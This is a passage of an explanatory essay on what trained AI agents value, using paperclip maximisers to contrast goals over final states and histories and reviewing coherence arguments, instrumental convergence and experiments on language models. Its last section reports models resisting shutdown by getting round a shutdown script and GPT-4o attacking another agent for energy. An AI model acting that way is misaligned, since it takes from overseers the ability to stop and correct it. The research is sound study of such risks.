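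The final count differs from paperclip-time in the same way that ending up with something differs from having it throughout. An early fire from which the agent fully recovers doesn't change the final count, just as a temporary loss of control doesn't change who is in charge at the end.

One commenter objected that states contain records. If somebody wrote every event in a logbook, an agent could have preferences about the past by having preferences about the logbook's final contents. Byrnes replied with two extreme cases. If the agent can alter the logbook, it will, and it will behave like any other agent that pursues a future state. If nobody can ever alter it, he thinks it is more helpful to describe the agent as having preferences over histories, with the logbook as a detail of how the designers built it. The commenter had also pointed out that the world contains too many records for anybody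 to falsify them all consistently. This would protect the production total only if the agent's goal depended on all those records together, and such a goal would be much harder to specify than one based on a single counter.

A more radical version of the objection comes from physics. If the laws of physics also work backwards, the exact state of the universe at the horizon determines everything that happened before it. The two histories must then leave traces other than the two lumps of metal on the shelf. Melting the paperclips released heat and moved atoms, so the universe would never be exactly the same as if nobody had made them. Byrnes accepts that a ranking of final states is in this sense equivalent to a ranking of histories, but considers this equivalence an irrelevant technicality. A simple preference, such as one for telling the truth now, would become an unfathomably complicated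 preference about the positions of atoms decades later.

His reply is convincing for paperclips. Counting the paperclips on a shelf only requires looking at it, but working out how many somebody once made and melted would require running the laws of physics backwards from the final positions of all the atoms and all the escaping heat. The final state might contain that information, but no one could write down a utility function based on it without first describing the history.

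### Several dates

The boundary is less clear when an agent cares about more than one date. In a later exchange, Byrnes wrote that caring about the world in both AD 3000 and AD 4000 is still a preference purely over future states, as long as moments while the agent is acting don't play a big part in the decision. A commenter then asked why an agent that can care about several dates couldn't also care about what happens while it acts. The commenter saw keeping humans in control as just a preference that they be in control at every future moment.

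By Byrnes's test, whether paperclip-time counts as a preference over future states depends on when the agent stops working relative to the horizon. Suppose the agent makes ten paperclips per period for ten periods, stops, and leaves all 100 in a safe warehouse for another 1,000 periods. It accumulates 550 paperclip-periods while it works and 100,000 afterwards, so more than 99 per cent of the total comes after its course of action. If the horizon falls at the end of period 10 instead, the whole total comes during the course of action, although the utility function still adds up paperclips over periods in the same way. The classification of the production total is less sensitive to the horizon, because making paperclips is usually part of the course of action.

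Another commenter pointed out that the length of a moment is also a choice. In the commenter's example, somebody planning a school day can treat each lesson as a single state, but for somebody thinking about what the history lesson covers, a state may be as long as the Iron Age. If a paperclip is made and destroyed within one period, the count at the end of that period is the same as if the paperclip had never existed. If periods last a second, the paperclip appears in the record and adds to paperclip-time.

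Several commenters rejected the contrast. One noted that earlier technical work on corrigibility had defined rewards and utilities over histories, or given a reward at every step, so caring only about future states might be a simplification from thought experiments. Another argued that preferences over trajectories are the purest form of consequentialism, because a trajectory consists of physical consequences. The same commenter thought that even histories leave out whether an AI can be switched off, because that depends on what would happen if somebody tried, which may never appear in the actual history. Similarly, two warehouses that never catch fire can have identical histories even though only one has a working sprinkler system. None of the three paperclip maximisers would value the sprinklers except for the fires they might put out.

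The argument resumed in 2025, after Byrnes again discussed the idea that advanced AIs would care only about outcomes. A commenter said he had misunderstood Yudkowsky, whose agents have utilities over whole worlds or the paths those worlds take through time, not over states in the far future. The commenter also challenged Byrnes to write down the utility function he had in mind, because a goal that sounds simple in words might be so complex that an AI would be unlikely to learn it. Byrnes replied that any preference can be expressed as a utility function, so you can't predict an agent's behaviour from the fact that it has one unless you restrict what the function can depend on. Another commenter defended Yudkowsky, saying that he usually states or implies what an agent cares about before he tests it for consistency, as in his example of a man at a hospital who cares only about the number of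 lives saved.

Byrnes added that he might be misreading Yudkowsky. By then the two sides disagreed mostly about what Yudkowsky had meant, since both accepted that a utility function over unrestricted histories is compatible with any behaviour.

### Why any behaviour can maximise something

*Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2018) made that point prominent. Coherence arguments are meant to show that an agent should maximise expected utility, because if it doesn't, some other strategy would do better in at least one situation and never do worse. Yudkowsky's example is a diner who repeatedly pays a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one and another cent to swap it back, losing money each time and ending up with the same pizza.

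But this assumes that the diner cares about which pizza he ends up with. Byrnes suggests that he may enjoy making the waiter run back and forth, and so be buying cheap entertainment. The same difficulty arises with the paperclip maximiser that melts and remakes its paperclips when metal is scarce. An observer who thought it valued the final count would think it was defeating its own purpose, but it does very well if it values making paperclips.

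Shah showed that such an excuse is always available. Take a robot that only twitches. Let h be the history so far and a the action it takes next, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the robot would in fact take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

The robot gets the highest possible score at every step, so it maximises this function. The same construction works for a rock, or for a paperclip maximiser that suddenly throws its stock into the sea. (If an episode can end early, the function should also give the agent nothing after it first departs from the rule, because otherwise departing might earn it more later.) AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the same point with a utility function that rates the actual history above every other. If all behaviour maximises some utility function of this kind, knowing that an agent maximises one doesn't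 help us predict whether it will protect its paperclips, or do anything else.

Restricting utility to the final state blocks this construction. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* explicitly makes this restriction by having the agent value only the state at a final time T. In its setting, the current state and the agent's action determine the next state with certainty. The restriction works only if the agent values some final states more than others, because otherwise every policy is optimal, including twitching.

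Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepted Shah's logic but thought it missed the connection people care about. He proposed that a system is goal-directed if treating it as a maximiser is the most efficient way to predict it. For example, we can usually predict a chess program best by asking which move would help it win. But a short program that prints "twitch" repeatedly predicts the twitching robot just as well as a much longer one that models the whole world and works out which twitch has the highest utility. The robot's utility function therefore explains nothing that a simpler description doesn't.

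Shah replied that he had given a similar account himself, but that it couldn't support an argument about AI risk. He said that for many people without technical knowledge, the best model of a laptop is that it wants something, yet laptops aren't going to take over the world. Another commenter found the test hard to use, because checking whether the maximiser model predicts a system efficiently requires working out what the system will do, and by then one may already know whether it is dangerous.

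Even so, Fernandez's test is useful because it separates the twitching robot from all three paperclip maximisers. Somebody who knows that an agent values the production total can predict that it will guard its factory, neglect its warehouse and melt finished paperclips when wire runs short. A short description of the goal is therefore enough to predict much of the agent's behaviour, even though the goal concerns a history. The test depends more on how easily a goal can be described than on whether it concerns states or histories.

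*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) makes two other objections. A behaviour can be possible for a coherent agent and still be very unlikely, and coherence depends on an agent's actual preferences and beliefs, not just on how its behaviour looks. Grace imagines an assistant that buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades for $2 to add morning classes, and then saves $1 by agreeing to go only in the evenings. An observer could say that the assistant wanted exactly this sequence. But if it actually wants its owner to have a good membership and more money, and weighs the two inconsistently, it has wasted money by its own standard and has a reason to change.

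Grace compares this to two parked cars. The couple in one are happy to sit there, while the couple in the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Only the second couple have a reason to settle their disagreement and drive off. She expects agents that remove such conflicts to become less wasteful versions of themselves, and seldom agents that value an exact series of twitches. She doesn't conclude that advanced AI will be goal-directed, because nobody knows how strong the pressure towards consistency is, and people have remained inconsistent in some choices for a very long time.

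Shah answered that the argument works if we assume an agent cares about fairly simple things, but that this assumption already contains the goal-directedness. Yudkowsky has since argued that training supplies the goal-directedness, because a learning process that scores an agent on later outcomes will weed out strategies that run in circles. This seems right, but what counts as running in circles depends on what is scored. When metal is scarce, training that scored the final stock of paperclips would discourage melting and remaking them, while training that scored production would encourage it.

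### Turner's three classes

The AI researcher Alex Turner showed in 2021 that the strength of instrumental convergence also varies with what utility can depend on. His example is an agent that looks at a black-and-white image for 50 steps and flips one pixel at each step. If it flips the first pixel on the first step, it "dies", and nothing it does afterwards changes what it sees. If it flips the second pixel instead, it stays in control.

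Suppose the image has 100 × 100 pixels. An agent that survives the first step has 10,000 choices at each of the remaining 49 steps, which lead to 10,000⁴⁹, or 10¹⁹⁶, different sequences of images. An agent that dies can see only one sequence. If a utility function over sequences of images ranks the one after death highest, swapping that sequence's utility with any other's gives a function that favours survival. Each function that favours death therefore has 10¹⁹⁶ rearranged versions that favour survival. By Turner's comparison, randomly picking the same atom twice from all those in the universe is about 10¹¹⁷ times more likely than randomly picking a utility function of this kind that favours dying.

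The result disappears if utility can also depend on the agent's own actions. After death, the agent can still choose among 10,000 pixels at every step. Its choices don't affect the image, but different choices produce different histories of actions, so there are as many possible histories after death as after survival. For every utility function that favours one first move, a rearranged version favours the other. Turner concludes that the best behaviour for a typical function of this kind looks like random twitching.

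He also considered agents whose utility is a discounted sum of a reward for each state. In his example the image has 2 × 2 pixels, and the agent stays in its last state forever, so its long-run average reward depends on that state alone. It can reach 16 final images if it survives and one if it dies. If it must flip exactly one pixel at each step, it can reach only eight images on any step, which halves the ratio. The table gives the results for the small image over 50 steps.

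| What utility can depend on | Versions that favour survival for each one that favours death | Instrumental convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Images and actions, in any pattern | 1 | none |
| Images, in any pattern | about 3 × 10²⁹ | strong |
| A reward for each state, added up | 16 | moderate |

Moving from states to histories can therefore strengthen convergence enormously when the histories contain only observations, but remove it when they also include actions. So caring about more than future states may not be enough to make an agent safer. Turner also notes that including the agent's last action in its next observation turns the first kind of history into the second. This is the same move as adding a running total to the state, and it removes the convergence because a dead agent can then receive as many different observations as a living one. Reversible physics has a similar effect if the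 agent can observe the whole state of the world, because each list of actions then leads to a different state.

These figures give every rearranged utility function equal weight, but designers are unlikely to pick goals that way. They also describe classes of goals, not individual goals. An agent that values only its own production might need a record of its actions to define its goal, which would put it in the class with no convergence, but it still has a strong reason to stay alive and make paperclips. Paperclip-time belongs in the last class, with N_t as the reward for each state. The production total doesn't fit there if the state includes only the stock, because making five paperclips and losing five leaves the same stock as doing nothing.

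In 2023 Turner added a note that the result was correct in its narrow technical claims but practically irrelevant to alignment. He had treated reward functions as goals and assumed that agents behave optimally. He no longer thought either was realistic for trained systems. The note doesn't change the mathematical result for ideal agents such as the paperclip maximiser.

### What makes the distinction a real one

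To distinguish valuing states from valuing histories, a theorist has to say what a state contains before choosing the utility function. If theorists can add a record of past events to the state whenever a goal requires one, every goal becomes a goal about the final state. For paperclips, a reasonable state would list the objects that exist at a moment and their locations, including any physical counters, but not totals that exist only in the theorist's notes.

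The utility function also has to be reasonably simple in those terms. Without this restriction, any ranking of histories could be rewritten as a ranking of final arrangements of atoms if physics is reversible, and Shah's construction would let a list of approved actions count as a goal. Given Turner's result, actions should also count separately only if the goal is really about them, as it is for an agent that values producing paperclips itself.

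Finally, the evidence has to cover more than one sequence of behaviour, since a single sequence fits too many goals. Suppose each agent can accept any of three offers, and for each one it accepts, it gives up one paperclip that it would otherwise have made and kept until the horizon. The first offer prevents a fire that would destroy 1,000 paperclips but leave the metal and ample time to remake them. The second makes 1,000 extra paperclips and melts them down before the next count, with no loss of metal. The third raises the reading on the factory's counter by 1,000 without making anything.

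| The agent values | Prevent the fire | Make and melt 1,000 | Alter the counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final count | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| Paperclip-time | accepts | refuses | refuses |
| Production total | refuses | accepts | refuses |
| The counter's reading | refuses | accepts | accepts |

A theorist can redescribe any of these goals as a preference over final augmented states, but that won't change any answer in the table. The agent that values production and the one that values the counter's reading behave alike until somebody offers to alter the counter, so writing both goals as Q_T hides the difference between them. Paperclip-time is harder to classify, because each of its terms depends only on the state at one moment, yet the agent will use resources to prevent a fire that leaves the final count unchanged.

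## What it means to say that such an agent cares

An agent that gives up new paperclips to save old ones from a fire seems to care about them, but "care" can refer to how an agent is disposed to choose or to what it feels. A person who cares about her garden spends her weekends watering and fencing it, and she is also upset when frost kills the roses. In people the disposition and the feeling usually go together, so we use one word for both.

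If caring means being disposed to choose in certain ways, we can measure how much the agent cares about a particular loss by how many paperclips it would give up to prevent it. Its utility function, beliefs, options and way of making decisions together determine that number, which can be zero. The agent may also care about something only as a means to an end. For example, an agent that maximises the final number of paperclips cares about its present stock only because that stock affects the final number.

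The utility function leaves open whether the agent feels anything. Arbital includes the well-known line that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but such an AI could still have feelings about paperclips. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that the agent in the classic story could be sentient and would still kill everybody and turn the galaxies into paperclips. Two maximisers with the same utility function could fight a fire in the same way even if one was distressed and the other felt nothing. But if the distressed one would give up a paperclip just to feel better, it would also value its own comfort, so it would not be a pure paperclip maximiser.

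Whether the agent has feelings may matter more to how people should treat it. Carlsmith thinks being nice includes giving some weight to what other agents want, even if their values are very different, and he is unusually open to including agents that aren't sentient. On that view, somebody who melted a peaceful maximiser's paperclips for no good reason might wrong it even if it felt nothing.

### Five human responses to losing one's work

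Carlsmith also imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding people who like paperclips. They spend most of their own resources making them and keep boxes of them at home. Suppose one of these people responds to losing the paperclips she has made as people often respond to losing their work. She would agree with a paperclip maximiser about a lot, because both want more paperclips, but each of the responses below would lead her to choose differently from the maximiser.

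The maximiser in the table values either the final number of paperclips or paperclip-time. Every paperclip that isn't destroyed lasts until the horizon, which is far off.

| Response | Choice | The collector | The maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pride in having made it | Save 100 paperclips of one's own from a fire, or 101 that somebody else made | saves her own 100 | saves the 101 |
| Attachment to the particular object | Melt an old paperclip to make two new ones | refuses | accepts |
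| Grief over what is past | Stop the machines for a day of mourning | stops them | keeps them running |
| More weight on losses than on equal gains | Keep 1,000 paperclips, or take an even chance of having 900 or 1,110 | keeps the 1,000 | takes the chance |
| Anger at the destroyer | Give up one paperclip to punish, in secret, a raider who will never return | punishes him | leaves him alone |

An agent that values its own production comes closer to pride than the others, because it would keep a reel of wire from a rival even if the rival could make more paperclips from it. But it loses interest in its paperclips once it has made them. The collector might give up a paperclip to correct a newspaper that credited her work to somebody else, whereas the agent would gain nothing from the correction. It would leave its own 100 paperclips in the fire, since the fire can't change the fact that it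 made them.

### Attachment and replacement

Suppose the old paperclip in the table is thick enough to make two ordinary ones. The collector has had it on her desk for twenty years and won't melt it. If metal were scarce, any of the three agents would melt it, unless the agent valued paperclip-time and the horizon was too close for the two new paperclips to make up for the time lost in making them.

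The political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defended refusals like the collector's. He described a bias towards keeping something of value even when something of greater value could replace it. A person might value a thing as the particular valuable thing it is, or because of its special relation to her. Cohen also considered the idea that people must accept some things as given instead of trying to improve them. A paperclip maximiser treats paperclips as the only valuable things, yet it has no bias towards keeping the ones it has.

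Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the book of that name in which Cohen's essay appears, expresses the bias as a sum. Cohen did not think people should keep existing things at any price. If x is the value of the existing thing, y the value of its replacement and Δ(x) the extra value that x has as the particular thing it is, then replacing it is right only if

y − x > Δ(x)

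Suppose that every paperclip is worth 1 and that the collector's attachment to her old one adds 1.5. She would refuse to exchange it for two new ones, because it is worth 2.5 to her, but she would accept three. The maximiser has no such attachment (Δ(x) = 0), so it would accept two.

A single refusal doesn't prove that an agent is attached to anything. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (Sass, 2021) argues that consequentialists, who judge actions by the value of their outcomes, can explain many cases like Cohen's by treating a thing's historical significance as a source of value. Designers could similarly build an agent that counted the first paperclip ever made as a thousand paperclips. It would refuse to melt that paperclip to make two new ones, but only because it counted the original as more than two.

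A difficulty that Bader raises for Cohen suggests a better test. Suppose somebody melts the collector's old paperclip against her wishes and gives her two new ones, and in time she becomes equally attached to those. Together they are now worth 5 to her, so she would refuse to exchange them for three, although she would have exchanged the original for three. She ends up with fewer paperclips than she could have had, but by her present values nothing needs correcting. Where she ends up therefore depends on the order in which people make their offers, whereas an agent that merely counts some paperclips for more than others would accept the three whether or not it had already received the two.

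Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, gives a more psychological account. People become attached to things that are part of their lives, even things of fairly neutral value, and breaking those attachments hurts. This fits an old paperclip on a desk rather well. But even if the maximiser could become attached to a paperclip and suffer from losing it, the pain wouldn't stop it from melting the paperclip, because it chooses only by how many paperclips will result.

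Carlsmith compares the paperclip maximiser to a total utilitarian, who thinks the best outcome is the one with the greatest total welfare. Each wants to fill the universe with a single pattern. For the utilitarian, this might be hedonium, an imagined material that produces pleasure as efficiently as possible. In theory, a utilitarian with enough power would have a reason to take existing people apart, because their bodies use atoms inefficiently. The collector's thick paperclip is similar, since it is already a paperclip but uses enough metal for two.

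Of the three objectives, paperclip-time is closest to total welfare, which also grows with how long good lives last. Both make existing things replaceable. Cohen objected, in a passage that Bader quotes, that when only the amount of value counts, the things that have it become "in a deep sense, dispensable". A total utilitarian would still have some reason to leave the collector's paperclip alone, because losing it would hurt her and her pain lowers the total. The maximiser would have a reason only if upsetting her was likely to result in fewer paperclips.

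### Grief, losses and anger

If a fire destroys its paperclips, an agent that values paperclip-time has lost something by its own standard, because its total will be lower than it could have been. But nothing it does next can change the paperclip-time already lost, so it has no reason to stop its machines. It might search the ashes for metal or for the cause of the fire, which an observer could mistake for mourning. It would stop searching when it no longer expected the search to lead to more paperclip-time.

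A past loss can still affect later choices if the agent's utility is, for example, the square root of its paperclip-time. A low running total then makes the agent more reluctant to gamble, as in the earlier example with the production total. A fire that lowers the total could therefore seem to have made the agent nervous, but it would be just as reluctant if nothing had burned and its total was low because it had started late.

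The gamble in the table also needs a second version. Suppose the collector gives each paperclip she loses twice the weight of one she gains. If she has 1,000 paperclips and is offered an even chance of gaining 110 or losing 100, she values the gamble at 55 − 100 = −45 and refuses. Now suppose she has 900 and can choose between gaining 100 for certain and an even chance of gaining 210 or nothing. As before, she can end up with 1,000 for certain or take an even chance of 900 or 1,110. But she no longer sees any of these results as a loss, so she compares a certain gain of 100 with an average gain of 105 and gambles.

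An agent whose utility is the number of paperclips it ends up with compares 1,000 with 1,005 both times and gambles both times. An agent whose utility is some other function of that number might refuse the gamble, but it would refuse both times. Designers could make an agent give losses extra weight, for example by subtracting two points for every paperclip destroyed, but its goal would then differ from all three objectives.

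Anger is harder to rule out by watching, because a maximiser may punish a raider to deter others. Let m be the number of paperclips that the punishment costs, r the reduction in the expected number of later raids, and L the number that each later raid would cost. For an agent that values the final count, punishing is worthwhile if

rL > m

A paperclip maximiser might be certain to lose 100 paperclips in a raid unless it punishes the raider. If the punishment uses up 30 paperclips and halves the chance of the raid, the agent ends up with 20 more paperclips on average than if it did nothing. Anyone who saw it hunt down the raider and wreck his cart could easily think it wanted revenge.

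The two motives can still lead to different choices. The maximiser would leave the raider alone if r was zero, but it would punish a raider who had tried and failed to destroy any paperclips if this deterred others well enough. It might even punish an innocent man if everybody believed he was guilty. An angry collector would probably stop being angry with him once she learned he was innocent.

Bostrom suggests that an agent could adopt a final goal of honouring its commitments, which would make the two harder to tell apart. An agent that had threatened to punish every raid, and had adopted this goal to make the threat credible, would punish the last raider in secret, as the collector would. But it would do so only because it had made the threat, whereas the collector can be furious about a raid she never expected.

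### Two opposite mistakes

All three agents would melt some of their paperclips for a machine that made enough new ones in the time left, so it would be a mistake to think that a maximiser loves its paperclips and would therefore never melt them. An agent that values the final count or paperclip-time would give up some production to guard a warehouse at serious risk. It may have no feelings, but that doesn't mean it would stand by while its paperclips burned. An agent that values the production total would also give up some production to guard its factory.

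A chess computer defends its queen even though it has no feelings about the piece, and a player who expected it to leave the queen undefended for that reason would lose a lot of games.

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) used a chess computer to explain why people describe machines in mental terms. He distinguished three ways of predicting its next move. Someone taking the physical stance traces the electrical energy through the machine, which would work in principle but would be hopelessly laborious. Someone taking the design stance works through the program, assuming that every part does its job. Dennett thought the best chess computers were already too complex for this, even for their designers. An opponent therefore takes the intentional stance, assuming that the computer has certain goals and information, and works out the most reasonable move.

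In Dennett's view, we can predict a chess computer's moves this way without deciding whether it is conscious or really has beliefs. The predicted move is the same whether we call its stored information "beliefs" or something more cautious. He remarked that a person can refuse to treat the computer this way and "accept its checkmates", that is, lose to it.

He extended the argument to creatures on a distant planet that had evolved by natural selection. Predicting what they would do by ascribing beliefs and desires to them is "conceptually innocent anthropomorphizing", because it assumes only that they are rational, perceive things and act, not that they share any peculiarly human attitudes or pleasures. The same limited assumptions work well for a paperclip maximiser. An observer who knows its goal, options and information can predict that it will guard its warehouse without assuming that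 it has any of the collector's five responses.

Dennett acknowledged that the intentional stance has weaknesses. Its predictions depend on what the system knows, and they can fail if the system is poorly designed. A maximiser that lets its warehouse burn may value producing paperclips rather than keeping them, may have time to replace them all, or may not have noticed the fire. An observer would have to rule out at least these explanations before concluding that it didn't care about paperclips.

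### Warnings about mental words

Bostrom warns that people tend to expect human drives in machines without reason, as when they say that a car didn't want to start or that a vending machine is taking a long time to think about their hot chocolate. He allows that an intelligent alien from a social species might resent free-riders or worry about its reputation, since it too would have evolved. An artificial mind need not care about such things for their own sake, "not even to the slightest degree", though it might still protect its reputation to deter raiders.

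He borrows an example from Yudkowsky about old science-fiction magazines, whose covers sometimes showed a monstrous alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found the woman attractive and apparently never asked whether a giant insect would. Readers can make the same mistake by projecting their own feelings about paperclips onto a maximiser. They may imagine it heartbroken because they would be heartbroken to see their own life's work burn, or they may find it hard to believe that any intelligent agent would fight to save paperclips because they think of them as worthless.

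McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, criticised AI researchers for naming parts of their programs after the abilities they hoped to produce. He called such names wishful mnemonics, and his examples included "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL". A researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what he should be showing, and may mislead himself more than anyone. McDermott advised calling the loop "G0034" and then trying to convince people that it carries out some part of understanding. Mitchell (2021) quotes this advice in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*.

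Mitchell finds the same habit in later descriptions of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. One of its developers said that it only "thought it would win" towards the end of a match. Mitchell accepts that experts may mean this as shorthand, but she argues that it can mislead the public and unconsciously influence how the experts themselves think about their systems.

Her objection and Dennett's defence are compatible if an observer can state what the mental word stands for without using the word. McDermott's substitution, which replaces the word with a meaningless label, is a good way to check. Suppose an agent always takes the action with the highest expected G0034, where G0034 is the number of paperclips at the horizon. Anybody can still work out when the agent will guard its paperclips and when it will melt them. But if "the agent loves its paperclips" becomes "the agent G0035s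 its paperclips", nobody can predict anything until somebody explains what G0035 does.

The paperclip maximiser passes this check easily because its inventors defined it by its goal. With a real program, someone has to find something inside it that works like a goal before the word is justified.

A practical rule is to restate claims about caring by naming the quantity the agent counts and the choice it would make. "It cares about its warehouse" could become "it maximises the final count, and would stop its factory for one period to keep raiders out if the chance of a raid was above one in five". "It wouldn't mind a fire" could become "it maximises the final count, and wouldn't give up a single paperclip to prevent a fire that left it enough metal and time to remake everything". To restate "it wants revenge", somebody would have to say whether the agent would still punish the raider in secret,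 at a loss to itself, after the last raid. "It grieves for its paperclips" can't be restated this way if the agent would act the same without the grief. The claim is then purely about feeling, and the agent's utility function is no evidence for or against it.

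## What is known about the objectives of trained AI systems

The designers of a trained system choose a reward, a number that a learning algorithm uses to adjust the system. They don't set the system's goal directly, so they have to find out what the adjustments produced. A system that was rewarded for making paperclips might value any of the three totals or the reward itself, or it might have nothing that deserves to be called a goal.

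### Reward and goal

Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training a system with reward generally won't make it want reward. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. Such an agent would rather get the reward for eating pizza without eating any than eat pizza without the reward. He has in mind algorithms that make a system more likely to repeat what it did before a high reward. This changes how the system acts, but need not make it want the reward.

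A note that Turner added in 2023 limits the claim to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly without using a model to predict what each action will lead to. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on LessWrong, reports that the writer Gwern disagreed with Turner and held that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The clearest case is an agent that predicts the reward from each available plan and carries out the one with the highest prediction. Such an agent aims at reward, or at least at its own prediction of it, so whether Turner is right about a given system depends on how that system learns and chooses actions.

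Even if a system learns to value paperclips, the reward may not determine whether it values the number it has made or the number that exist at the end. Suppose designers give it one point for each paperclip it makes, in a training factory where no paperclips are destroyed. The two totals then differ only by the starting stock, so a system that valued one would behave exactly like a system that valued the other and earn the same reward. The designers would discover the difference only after a fire, or when metal ran short and the system could melt its stock to make new paperclips.

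Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, discusses a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar that takes this uncertainty to an extreme. It assumes that a system is equally likely to learn any reward function that would have led to the best behaviour in training, however that function treats new situations. Thorstad finds this implausible, because a system that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes has learned what theft is, and so probably won't steal an albino snake either. He is probably right about theft, but the factory is a harder case, because "paperclips made" and "paperclips in existence" are both simple ideas and nothing in the training favours one over the other.

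### What language models say they prefer

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to find the utility functions of language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or an asteroid devastating the Earth, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. They generally asked each question ten times and swapped the order of the two options.

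Since a model doesn't always give the same answer, they treated the utility of each outcome as a random quantity with an average μ and a variance σ². The probability that a model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If x's average is one point higher than y's and both variances are 1, the model should choose x about 76 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues chose the averages and variances that best fitted the answers, and checked how well they predicted the model's preferences on other pairs. The predictions improved with the size of the model. In the largest models, fewer than one per cent of sampled triples formed a loop, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x.

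Mazeika and colleagues designed 20 two-step Markov processes, in which the next state depends only on the present one and chance, to test whether models value some things as means to others. Each process has two starting states and two final states. Suppose one final state is worth 1 and the other 0, and the two starting states have a 70 per cent and a 20 per cent chance of leading to the better one. A model that values the starting states only for where they lead should give them utilities of 0.7 and 0.2. The researchers looked for the rewards at the two final states that best explained a model's utilities for all four states, and called the remaining mismatch the instrumentality loss.

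This loss fell substantially as models' scores rose on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. It stayed much higher when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work lowering the chance of a promotion. The formula therefore fitted well only with realistic probabilities, whereas a flexible enough formula might fit almost any set of answers. This is good evidence that the more capable models' answers reflect how some outcomes serve as means to others.

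But stated preferences between described outcomes do not show whether a system acts for the sake of the final state or of what exists along the way. Suppose a scenario starts with a full warehouse, with or without sprinklers, and ends with the warehouse either full or burnt. An agent that values the final paperclip count and one that values paperclip-time would both prefer the full warehouse, and both would value the sprinklers for making that ending more likely. The method also fits rewards only to the endings, so it isn't designed to detect whether a model values what exists before them.

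In another experiment from the same paper, models chose between $1,000 now and various sums after one to 60 months. GPT-4o's answers closely followed a hyperbolic curve, which falls steeply at first and then flattens, instead of the constant discount factor that reinforcement learning normally uses. This shows how the delay before receiving money affects the model's choices, but not whether the model values receiving money or having it, because the models weren't asked what the $1,000 would be worth if a thief took it the next day.

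Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which one painting a model would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. The largest models named the option with their highest utility just over 60 per cent of the time. That is far above chance if there are many paintings to choose from, but the utilities don't explain the many other answers, and the test covered only what the models said they would do. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones might answer differently.

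Perrier and Bennett (2025) raise a more general objection in *Position: Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*. They argue that an agent built around a language model has no lasting state of its own, even with external memory and tools, and that it responds partly at random and is sensitive to wording. They therefore doubt that it can hold a goal over time as an ordinary agent does. Mazeika and colleagues had tested part of this and found that the utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version stayed much the same across seven languages, different phrasings and long stretches of unrelated computer code. This answers the point about wording fairly well, but giving the same answers in many separate conversations doesn't prove that an agent would pursue one goal through a long task.

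### Agents that have something to keep

A better test would let a system act. Its goal might then turn out to be a level to hold rather than a total to maximise. An agent that wants 1,000 paperclips at all times could minimise

|N_1 − 1,000| + |N_2 − 1,000| + … + |N_T − 1,000|

An agent whose goal is to have 1,000 paperclips would replace any lost in a fire, as would an agent that values paperclip-time, but it would stop its machines at 1,000. To tell which goal an agent has, somebody has to offer it more than 1,000 paperclips.

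*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct* (2025) describes agents that had to maintain their energy to survive. In the most extreme trials, two agents faced a shortage, and each could attack the other for its energy or share its own. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials, but in only 16.7 per cent when the prompt presented the situation as a game. Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked, and shared its energy in 83.3 per cent of trials without the game framing and in all trials with it. GPT-4.1 neither attacked nor shared. The reported averages and spreads are consistent with six trials per condition. If so, a different outcome in one trial would change a percentage by about 17 percentage points.

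The large effect of the word "game" suggests that GPT-4o's attacks didn't come from a fixed objective of keeping its energy up. The shortage also makes it hard to tell whether an agent is trying to hold its energy at a certain level or maximise it, because an agent that is nearly out of energy needs more in either case.

Thorstad describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues that came closer to threatening an agent's work. They gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut them down. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got round the script and went on answering in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4, whose rate fell to 2 per cent when the instruction took priority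 over all others. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether once the instructions explained how to comply.

Thorstad concludes that unclear instructions may explain much of the resistance to shutdown, and the later results support him. But shutting a model down only stopped it from finishing its work and didn't delete the answers it had already given. A model that valued the number of correct answers existing at the end would therefore have had the same reason to resist as one that valued the number it ever produced.

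To distinguish these objectives, an experiment would have to threaten the finished work. Suppose an agent can write ten files an hour, and a program is about to delete its first 50. The agent can give up an hour's writing to block the program, or let it delete the files and restore them from a backup just before the deadline at no cost. An agent that valued the final number of files would keep writing and restore the 50 at the end. One that valued having files throughout would block the program if the deadline was far enough away, and one that valued writing files would keep writing and ignore the backup. However, a language model told to "have as many files as possible at noon" would probably keep writing and restore the files at the end simply because of the instruction. To learn what training had added, the researchers would have to use an instruction that didn't specify when the files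 should exist, or vary that detail and see which behaviour persisted.

An agent may also lose its original goal during a long task. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), agents traded shares over several simulated quarters, and some had to switch between goals such as maximising profit and minimising emissions. At the end, the researchers asked the agents what their goal was and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to sort the answers into the original goal, the competing goal and mixtures of the two. The answers can reveal that an agent has lost track of its instructions, but its trades are better evidence of what it was pursuing, because it could name the right goal and still buy the wrong shares.

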